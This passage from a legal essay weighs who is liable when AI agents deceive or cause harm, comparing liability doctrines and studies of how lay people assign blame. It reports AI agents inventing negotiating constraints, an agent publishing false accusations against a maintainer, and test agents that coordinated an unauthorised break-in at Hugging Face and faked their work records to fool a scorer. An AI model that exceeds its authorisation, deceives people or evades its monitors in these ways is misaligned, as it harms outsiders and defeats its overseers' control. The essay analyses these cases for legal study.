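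The doctrine of natural and probable consequences goes further. Traditionally, it makes a person who helps with one crime also liable for another that an accomplice predictably commits along the way. Gabriel Hallevy extended it to programmers and users of AI in 2010. If the dealer had told his agent to lie about a machine's age and the agent had also forged a safety certificate, he might be liable for both. But the dealer planned no crime, so Hallevy's model makes him liable only for offenses that require no more than negligence, which excludes fraud.

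Even where a first crime exists, the doctrine is controversial because it punishes people for crimes they did not intend. The Model Penal Code left it out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) for a similar rule, under which users are liable for a further crime they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). In England, a jury may now infer intent from foresight, but foresight can no longer replace intent.

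A more promising approach focuses on the decision to deploy the agent. Gervais and Nay argue that releasing a powerful system without adequate safeguards can be reckless if the people responsible knew of the risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. To show what deployers can now be expected to know, they ran a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, in which one agent had to keep costs down and the other had to bring in revenue. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nothing in their instructions suggested such tactics.

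The experiment gives the general point only modest support. Gervais and Nay report no rate of misrepresentation, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the tests with little human guidance. Human negotiators also commonly pretend to have a smaller budget, which is much less serious than forging a certificate. The dealer's own test results are far better evidence of what he knew.

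Recklessness works well for the injury variant but less well for the money variant, because most fraud offences require more than recklessness. The Model Penal Code does contain a minor offence of deceptive business practices, which covers false written statements made to obtain property. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they were neither knowingly nor recklessly deceptive. In a state with such a provision, the dealer who ignored the 3% figure could be guilty of this offence but not of fraud. The danger is that "knowing the risk" could come to mean knowing that AI is unpredictable. Every deployer knows that, so recklessness should require awareness of something more specific.

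### New offences for users and developers

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers these doctrines insufficient. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend it, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent is not a legal person. Human helpers hired online may not know what they are part of, and unless one of them did, nobody is liable.

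Across five scenarios with four roles each, the paper finds only one role clearly liable, ten possibly liable and nine not liable. These counts make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which existing law cannot convict in any scenario. The paper also assumes that the developer could not foresee the crime, which is no longer safe to assume for an agent that lies to make money.

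To fill the gap, the paper proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. It compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable under English law even if they were not careless. The paper also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers for harms that threaten society as a whole.

The offence of bypassing safeguards would not obviously cover the dealer, who never switched on the check. Strict liability would cover him, but it would also cover a dealer who had used the check and limited the agent to certificates on file, if the agent still deceived someone. Under the Animals Act the keeper pays compensation, which is easier to justify without fault than a criminal record. Since *Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), Canadian courts have allowed defendants charged with regulatory offences to escape conviction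 by proving that they took all reasonable care. With that defence, the new offence would punish roughly the same people as the test of impermissible risk, but the dealer would have to prove that he took care.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay take a different view of intent itself. They argue that the law has never used it simply as a description of what goes on in someone's head. A contract can bind a man who claims he was joking, and a company without a mind can commit crimes. Courts could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while leaving the responsibility with the humans behind it. Five factors would guide them:

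1. Autonomy and initiative: does the system choose its own means?
2. Goal persistence: does it keep pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles?
3. Inducement of reliance: did its designers build it to win people's trust?
4. Opacity: is its behaviour impossible to reconstruct?
5. Deployment context: does it work in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people?

The sales agent does well on the first two because it invented the certificate when the buyer hesitated. Gervais and Nay tested the second in fifty trials, in which an agent had to build a web server while they sabotaged its files and settings. The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up.

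In a civil case this could help the buyer. Under American law, principals are generally liable for lies that their agents tell within their authority, so a court that treated the forgery as intentional could make the dealer repay the €15,000. But *Operational Agency* points out that legal agency requires the consent of two persons, and software can't consent. The existing rule therefore doesn't cover software, though a court could extend it by analogy.

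The factors are less useful to a criminal court because they describe the agent, not the dealer. They can show that the certificate was no accident, but not that the dealer knew about it. The opacity factor is especially awkward, since it strengthens the case for liability when less is known. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may hold it against defendants if they cannot explain their own system. That is reasonable in a dispute about money, but in a criminal trial the prosecutor has to remove the doubt. Gervais and Nay largely accept this, since they expect some systems to meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law, which they want to keep as a last resort.

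An Australian case shows how far a court can take a functional idea of intent without a theory about machines. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* draws on the doctrine of systems intentionality, which finds a company's state of mind in how it organises its business. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), a college had dropped safeguards against misconduct by the agents who recruited its students, and the High Court upheld the finding that it had acted unconscionably. Omitting a document check one knows is necessary is quite similar. But the case was civil, and the people running the college knew the risks when they changed the system.

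### The sales agent on a causal graph

*Operational Agency* turns the functional approach into a procedure. It draws the people, companies and AI systems involved as points on a graph, with an arrow for each contribution. A court then gives each human contribution a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. It bases the weight on three kinds of evidence, which stand in for intent, foresight and care: the goal someone gave the system, the harm the system or its tests predicted, and the safeguards someone built in or left out.

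The paper's first worked example concerns copyright, but the method carries over to the invented case. The graph needs three arrows.

The first arrow runs from the dealer to the agent. Its weight is light on the goal, because raising sales is lawful and does not involve forgery. It is heavy on foresight, because the tests had found forgeries. If the agent had also logged a note such as "no inspection record found" before writing the certificate, the paper would treat the dealer as knowing what his own system had recorded. The weight is also heavy on care, because the dealer skipped a cheap check. Overall, the arrow probably deserves a heavy weight.

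The second arrow runs from the developer to the agent. Its weight is low if the developer tested the model in sales situations, warned the dealer and recommended the check, and high if the developer found the forgeries and kept quiet, or rewarded the model in training for closing sales by any means.

The third arrow runs from the agent to the buyer and represents the forged certificate. It only carries the effects of the first two arrows to the person harmed, so no blame attaches to it.

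The graph is a sensible way to organise the evidence, and it provides good evidence of recklessness or negligence, but not of fraud. The paper treats the agent's goal as evidence of human purpose, which works if a developer has designed a system to break the law. In unintended deception, however, the agent adopts the lie as a means to a lawful goal. A court that attributed that means to the dealer would be inventing the intent that has to be proved.

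The method could also be too harsh on developers. The paper suggests that they should not be able to plead ignorance of risks described in their training data. A large language model's training data describes almost every kind of crime, so almost every crime could count as foreseeable to its developer. The use of logs could make the method too lenient, because a company whose system records no warnings leaves less evidence against itself. The weights also have no fixed scale, as the paper admits, so two courts could draw the same graph and reach different results.

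Under this method, nobody is at fault if a careful developer could not have predicted the harm and no weak safeguard made it possible. To that extent, it protects the same people as the doctrine of permitted risk.

### Punishing the agent itself

Hallevy's third model holds the AI system itself liable instead of looking for a responsible human. If the system meets every element of an offence, including the mental ones, he sees no reason not to convict it. Courts convict companies, which have no bodies or feelings either.

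Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most careful defence of this idea and then reject it. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. They consider that case fairly easy because identifiable people had set the program up. They focus instead on what they call Hard AI Crimes, where no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

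In one example, two expert programmers each write part of the software for a self-driving car. The parts interact in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts steering into people wearing striped shirts. Other cases are hard because too many people contributed, or because each person's carelessness was too trivial to punish.

For such cases, Abbott and Sarch think punishing the AI could deter future harm and express society's condemnation. They answer the objection that an AI has no guilty mind in three ways. The law could impute a human's mental state to the AI, as it does with companies. It could also use offences that require no mental state, or define mental states for AI in terms of its behaviour. The idea is therefore coherent, but they reject it because it would require radical legal changes and could have serious drawbacks, such as harming innocent people connected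 with the system or encouraging the view that AI systems should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans and, if necessary, wider civil liability.

The injury variant is not a Hard AI Crime, because the dealer can be held responsible for recklessness. The money variant is closer to one, because the law deliberately excludes careless deception from fraud. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that if a court convicts the sales agent and deletes one copy, the dealer can start another, and if the court shuts down the whole model, it also stops thousands of uses that harmed nobody. Withdrawing a dangerous model may still be a good idea, but a regulator can order that without a conviction.

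### How far the two traditions differ

A dealer who had no idea that his AI agent forged documents is not guilty of fraud in Germany, England or the United States. If he knew how often it forged them, German lawyers would argue about conditional intent, English lawyers about whether he knew that a statement "might be" untrue, and American lawyers about reckless indifference. They would all look for evidence of much the same attitude, although the American federal offence is the hardest to prove on these facts.

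The common law also contains most of the objective limits that German scholars group under imputation. A risk counts for recklessness only if it is unjustifiable, which excludes roughly what German lawyers call permitted risk. The Model Penal Code normally requires the result to fall within the risk that made the conduct reckless or negligent, or at least to be the same kind of harm. This is close to the German requirement that the risk be realised in the result. An English case, *R v Dalloway* (1847), resembles that of the lorry driver and the cyclist. A man was driving a cart without holding the reins when a child ran in front of it and died. The judge told the jury to acquit him if he could not have saved the child even by using the reins.

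The remaining differences concern injury more than deception. German law punishes a person who negligently injures someone, while the Model Penal Code usually requires recklessness but can apply even if no one is injured. American and English courts can also convict the company itself.

The table applies each approach to a dealer who had seen the 3% figure and left the check off, and to a developer that had found forgeries in its own tests and told nobody.

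| Approach | What the prosecutor must prove | What the agent's autonomy does | Result for dealer and developer | Risk of punishing the blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective imputation | A forbidden risk that led to the harm, plus negligence for the injury or intent for fraud | Does not break the link to the humans | Both may be liable for the injury if due care would almost certainly have prevented it; fraud only with conditional intent | Low |
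| Existing American criminal law | The mental state that each offence names, plus causation where it requires a result | Makes knowledge and purpose hard to prove | Both may be guilty of reckless injury or endangerment; wire fraud is unlikely | Low |
| Innocent agency | A human who wanted the crime | None if a human wanted the crime; otherwise the doctrine fails | Neither is liable | Low |
| Strict liability, as in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* | The harm and a commonly known risk; for developers, a threat to society | Becomes almost irrelevant | Dealer liable; developer probably not, as one sale does not threaten society | High without a defence of reasonable care |
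| Five factors of Gervais and Nay | For a crime, still a human's recklessness or other guilty mind | Supports treating the lie as intentional, mainly in civil cases | Dealer may have to compensate the buyer; both may be criminally reckless | Moderate if courts carry the civil test into criminal law |
| *Operational Agency* | Human fault, shown through goals, predictions and safeguards | Makes the system's records the main evidence | Heavy weight for both; recklessness or negligence, not fraud | Moderate, because the weights are flexible |
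| Hallevy's direct liability | That the agent itself meets every element of the offence | Makes the agent a possible defendant | Agent convicted; the humans' liability is a separate matter | High for people who depend on the same model |

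## What real incidents and legal proceedings show

No prosecutor seems to have tested any of these approaches in a real case where an AI agent deceived someone on its own. The rulings closest to the invented case are civil decisions about false statements by chatbots and databases. The best-documented incident involving AI agents was mainly a break-in.

### False statements by chatbots and databases

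In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

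The tribunal understood Air Canada to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, so his trust in the chatbot did not relieve the airline of liability. The case resembles the money variant, since a customer relied on an automated statement and lost money. But nothing suggests that the chatbot gave the wrong answer to sell a ticket, so the answer was probably a mistake rather than deception.

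German courts have also treated companies as responsible for false statements made by their software. In 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel ruled against the operator of a company-information portal that had falsely reported that a firm faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automated, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish information this way. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by tax money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own.

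Both German courts ordered a company to stop spreading a falsehood. These rulings show that a company is responsible for what its system publishes. Because German civil law grants such orders without proof of fault, the rulings do not establish that anyone at the company was careless, let alone fraudulent.

A US court in Georgia examined fault in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court dismissed Walters's claim, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and OpenAI had warned users about errors. It also refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent in itself. This reasoning is close to the idea of permitted risk, but it would not help a dealer who had ignored his own test results.

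### False accusations by agents

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his position. According to Shambaugh, it had searched for information about him and presented invented details as facts. The agent's anonymous operator later claimed not to have ordered the post or read it in advance. The operator also released the agent's instructions, which told it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

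This case is closer to unintended deception than the chatbot cases, because the falsehoods seem to have served to pressure Shambaugh. He knew they were false, so the post could deceive only other readers. The operator's story is hard to check. If it is true, the operator let an agent with combative instructions publish without review, and damage to someone's reputation is an expected result of doing so. Germany's offences of insult and defamation require intent, so the operator would probably escape punishment there for the same reason as the dealer in the money variant.

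Another false accusation is alleged in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four organisations filed against five AI developers. The complaint alleges that an agent acting without human control sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and cites an ABC News story that attributes a false tip about an unsolved murder to an Anthropic model. If the allegation is correct, this may be the closest real case to deception by an autonomous agent, because the police had to decide whether to believe the tip. But the agent may have reported a wrong conclusion by mistake, and a court would need its records to find out.

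### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

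OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were told in the instructions that any other method would count as a failure. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored. About 95% of them ran on an experimental model OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

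Nobody ordered the attack. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Others called the attack out of scope but carried on because their task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

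### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Most of the attack was unauthorised access, which does not require deceiving anyone. When the agents did plan to deceive, their target was usually a machine. They expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any cheating, so they developed a way to make the records show different actions from those they had taken. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, and all were small, obvious tests. OpenAI had not set up a scorer to check the records for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting an answer they had already worked out.

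Fraud requires a human victim, and the investigators found only a few weak attempts to deceive people. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another chose a stolen account for requesting access to a restricted dataset because the account looked well established. This resembles the forged certificate, since the agent used a false sign of trustworthiness to influence a decision, but there is no evidence that the trick worked. In another case, an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner, but a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

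The investigators may have missed stronger examples. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. The model's account of the code submission did not make clear that the agent's description was deceptive. None of the agents tried to alert a human to what was happening. This silence is weaker evidence of deception than a false label, because some agents did not regard reporting as part of their task.

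### Did OpenAI create a forbidden risk?

The first test of objective imputation asks what people at OpenAI did with the warnings they had before the attack. The main events were these:

- May: Agents in training started using unauthorised message boards, according to OpenAI.
- 26 June: An agent gained administrator access to the shared software store.
- 4 July: The agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day.
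- 6 July: OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages.
- 7 July: OpenAI allowed the experiments to restart, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents.
- 8 July: Agents were exchanging messages through the new store.
- 11 July: The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.
- 13 July: Hugging Face shut them out.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the law should permit some of this risk. Developers need to know how well their models can hack before they release them, and a test with the usual filters on would partly measure the filters. OpenAI had deliberately switched the filters off for GPT-5.6 Sol. But turning off one safeguard makes the others more important, and the shared store was not designed to keep its users apart. Restarting a very large experiment three days after agents disrupted the store looks careless unless somebody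 had good reason to think the new store would contain them.

OpenAI is in a better position than the dealer in one respect, because it reacted to the warnings by pausing some experiments and working on the weakness that had given agents administrator access. A court would therefore need to know who approved the restart, what they had learned about the message boards, whether anyone had tested the new store and who was watching the agents once they were running. Wijk and colleagues do not answer these questions, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. German criminal law also requires an individual defendant, and the published facts do not identify one.

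### Did that risk cause the harm, and did anyone else take it over?

The second test is easier. Developers isolate hacking agents to stop them from attacking outsiders, and these agents attacked an outsider, so the harm is within the purpose of the precaution. It was also hardly outside ordinary experience after the events of June.

Whether due care would have prevented the attack depends on what due care required. When OpenAI replaced the store, it erased the messages but delayed the problem by less than a day. The new agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some had found a way to communicate by 17:00 the next day. If the law required only a clean copy of the store, OpenAI met its duty. But if OpenAI had to cut the agents off from any shared store with a route to the internet, or not restart at all, either step would almost certainly have prevented the attack, which would satisfy even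 the German courts' strict standard.

Hundreds of agents were working on the attack, so it would probably have succeeded even if none of them had falsely labeled its submissions. The damage came from uncontrolled hacking, so a prosecutor could not present it as the result of a deception.

On the third test, no responsible person seems to have taken over the risk. The agents found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, but leaving them there was at most careless. Agents also gave each other orders, and one coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, some of them to agents that then passed work on to others. None of these agents can relieve a human of responsibility. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents obeyed each other because their training had taught them to collaborate. If so, the developer's training may explain their behaviour, but the investigation did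 not cover it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, which could take weeks or months.

An expert could learn more by rerunning the agents under different conditions, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the experimental model, and the investigators could not use it. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the attack, so the model and the records may still be available to a court.

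Even if the break-in is attributable to someone at OpenAI, German law would probably not punish that person. Section 202a of the Criminal Code, on spying out data, requires intent, and there is no offence of negligent hacking. The same gap exists for careless deception.

### Why there are no hacking charges

The United States has a similar gap. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in October that no criminal charges had followed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. It also punishes reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack the test's own targets, and no published evidence suggests that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

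According to Mills, the likely defence is that the AI acted on its own and broke "the chain of intent". This phrase merges intent with the separate question of whether the agent's act breaks the link to the harm. Slabe (2026) is clearer about the result in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, writing that a human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but that no offence squarely fits the company.

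Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill to close this gap. As Mills summarises it, operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do. The rule for developers is close to negligence, and so to the test of impermissible risk. The rule for operators is harder to apply, because a court would have to decide whether the operator or the agent must be aware of the risk. Neither rule would cover the forged certificate, because the sales agent did not hack anything.

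Slabe proposes a broader offence, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence would not require any human to have a guilty mind, or the agent's conduct to match the definition of any crime. It would suit a laboratory that tests its own model. It fits the invented case badly because one company developed the model and another deployed it, and Slabe's wording would not clearly cover either.

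### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Public authorities have been less forgiving. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August and blamed a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California sued on 16 November.

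The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This places the fault in the decision to run the tests, as objective imputation would. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a criminal trial, ignoring the signs could amount to recklessness and missing them to negligence, but California's unfair competition law does not require the state to prove either.

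The suit's second theory, unlike the first, concerns deception. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. Humans made those promises, so the state can challenge them without attributing an AI agent's lie to the company. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them, but he uses this allegation to show how dangerous the models are.

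One allegation could be important for foreseeability. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. It would be very difficult to call the attack a surprise if most of those episodes came before 7 July, but if most came later, they would show little about what OpenAI should have expected. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards. That other laboratories have identified the challenge may explain why OpenAI feels singled out, but it also makes the danger easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

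### Other regulators and the defence that the AI did it

European regulators have moved more slowly. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes questions from the European Commission to both companies about how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations were expected as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument is stronger for OpenAI's experimental model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

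In American civil law, an agent's autonomy is becoming a weak defence. California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability. German scholars reach nearly the same position under the third test. According to Mills, the Federal Trade Commission has signalled that existing consumer-protection duties apply to autonomous systems without exception. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices even if nobody intended to deceive, so an American version of the dealer could break it through a certificate he had never seen. Of the measures discussed here, this ban comes closest to addressing the money variant, although it is not a criminal measure.

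### The Australian website

The incident that began most like the invented case took place in Australia. Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, describes how OpenAI's research team used an agent in June 2026 to research public medical spending on the internet. When the agent was blocked from some of the information, it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare website run by Services Australia, a government agency. Like the sales agent, it had an ordinary task and chose a forbidden way to complete it, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

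As far as is known, no person was deceived, so the case is close in structure but not in the kind of harm. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that someone intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI seems to have known. Australian law can find a company's guilty mind in its corporate culture, which might help a prosecution if the company had tolerated such methods. But an employee, agent or officer must still commit the physical act, and a court would have to stretch the word "agent" to include software.

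### How far case reports can be trusted

A handful of incidents cannot show how often agents deceive people. A break-in leaves traces and alerts the victim. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. A successful lie may never be discovered, so deception is probably underrepresented in the public record compared with break-ins.

Companies also control much of what becomes known. Slabe reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had previously missed. Slabe also cites a legal analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although the investigators state that they marked any removal important to their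 conclusions. They also admit that they wanted to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

Official statements need checking too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released" by OpenAI, whereas the investigators describe it as a research model never meant for production. The difference matters legally because duties that begin when a product reaches the market would not apply to a model that its developer never deliberately released.

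Single cases are much better at showing what companies should now expect. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that hundreds of isolated agents would not find each other and organise an attack. Anyone running a similar test today has a detailed public account of how agents did this, and would have to explain why they did not test the isolation first.

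## How lay people assign cause and blame

No jury seems to have decided a case like the dealer's, so the best evidence of how lay people would judge it comes from experiments. Participants read a short invented story in which a machine does something wrong, then say who caused the harm and who deserves blame. In the early studies, the questions were mainly about the machine. Two studies from 2026 also included questions about the people and companies around it, which are closer to what a court has to decide.

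### Early studies of lying machines

*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) found that most participants in the United States were willing to say that a robot had lied. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is out. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot. Among the 190 people who read that the manager was in her office, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot, and they blamed the robot as much as the man. Another 143 read that she had just left without Ken knowing, so his statement happened to be true. Of these, 75% said that the man had lied and 64% that the robot had. Most also thought the robot intended to deceive. The story partly settled these judgments in advance by stating that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, and it gave participants nobody else to blame. Kneer worried that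 people who blame a lying robot may put too little blame on the humans who use it.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared an employee, a company and a robot that each spread a polluting fertiliser. Their 513 participants ascribed knowledge and desire to all three about equally. But when the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less in this case than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look for a responsible human once there are real victims. They did not ask participants about any such human, so this explanation is untested.

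*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for it. When 498 people judged three kinds of deception by robots, those who read about a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest often implicated others, such as its designers. That case differs from the sales agent's, because somebody must have given the robot a camera, but nobody designed the agent to forge certificates. People are also not always more lenient toward machines, since *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that they blamed robots more than humans for giving moral advice.

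### When an AI hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, published in March 2026, describes five online experiments that María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran with almost 700 people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. His request is much like the dealer's instruction to raise sales. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, deserved blame and could foresee the outcome. The ratings were separate, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming Henry less.

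In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45. Their explanations most often mentioned intent or foresight (26%), then autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%).

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In the misuse version, Henry orders it to break into the accounts. In the two misalignment versions, the AI does something nobody asked for. In the first, it chooses only the means, as in the basic story. It also chooses the goal in the second, where Henry only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. The fourth experiment added the developer to two of these stories. The table gives the average ratings for cause, blame and foreseeability, in that order.

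| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 | not in the story |
| Henry asks for money, the AI chooses to hack | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 | not in the story |
| The AI chooses both goal and means | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 | not in the story |
| Henry orders the hack, the developer had ignored its test results | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 |
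| Henry asks for money, the developer had tested too little | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 |

Participants held Henry mainly responsible for a hack that he ordered and the AI carried out. When the AI chose the means itself, they held the AI mainly responsible, and whether it had also chosen the goal made no measurable difference.

The third experiment swapped the roles. When the AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, Henry received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. The AI received 26 for giving the vague instruction, about half of what Henry received for giving it. People therefore seem to treat an AI's choice as a real choice, but a less blameworthy one than a human's.

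### What the developer's presence does to the user

When the developer had tested too little, Henry's blame rating fell from 50 to 36 and his foreseeability rating from 42 to 25, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. The real effect of the developer's poor testing may be larger, because in this story Henry also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his blame. But the comparison is across two separate experiments, and the falls in his cause and blame ratings are only just statistically significant.

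A fifth experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components instead of adding a developer. A language model planned the hack and a tool executed it. Henry's blame fell to 28, although the story contained no new human and he had done nothing different. Adding almost any party seems to make the user look less important. A defence lawyer could exploit this by explaining at length how an agent works inside, even though the number of components has no legal bearing on what the user should have done.

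Participants also blamed a developer that had ignored its test results about as much as one that had tested too little. Criminal law usually treats the two differently, because the first developer knew of the danger and may have been reckless. But the comparison is imperfect, because the story with the ignored results also included a criminal user who could draw some of the blame.

The dealer falls between Henry and the developer. He set a harmless goal, like Henry, but he also ignored test results. No story included both facts, though a jury would probably judge him more like the developer than like Henry.

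### Who absorbs the AI's share of fault

A civil jury in the United States often has to divide fault into percentages, and it can't assign any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the share that jurors would have given it. Their 199 American participants each judged two of four stories, all with a loss of $100,000:

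- A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses a recording to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's advice to fast, despite a warning in an AI-written diet plan to see a doctor first.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business data to free up space.

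Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one story, most often in those about the novel and the deleted data, where the system had contributed to the harm. It made little difference how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used every day.

The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. For the leaked novel, three participants had all first assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Each reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The payments below assume that the author's fault reduces the compensation and that each defendant owes only its own share.

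| New split (author / company / editor) | Author receives if both can pay | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

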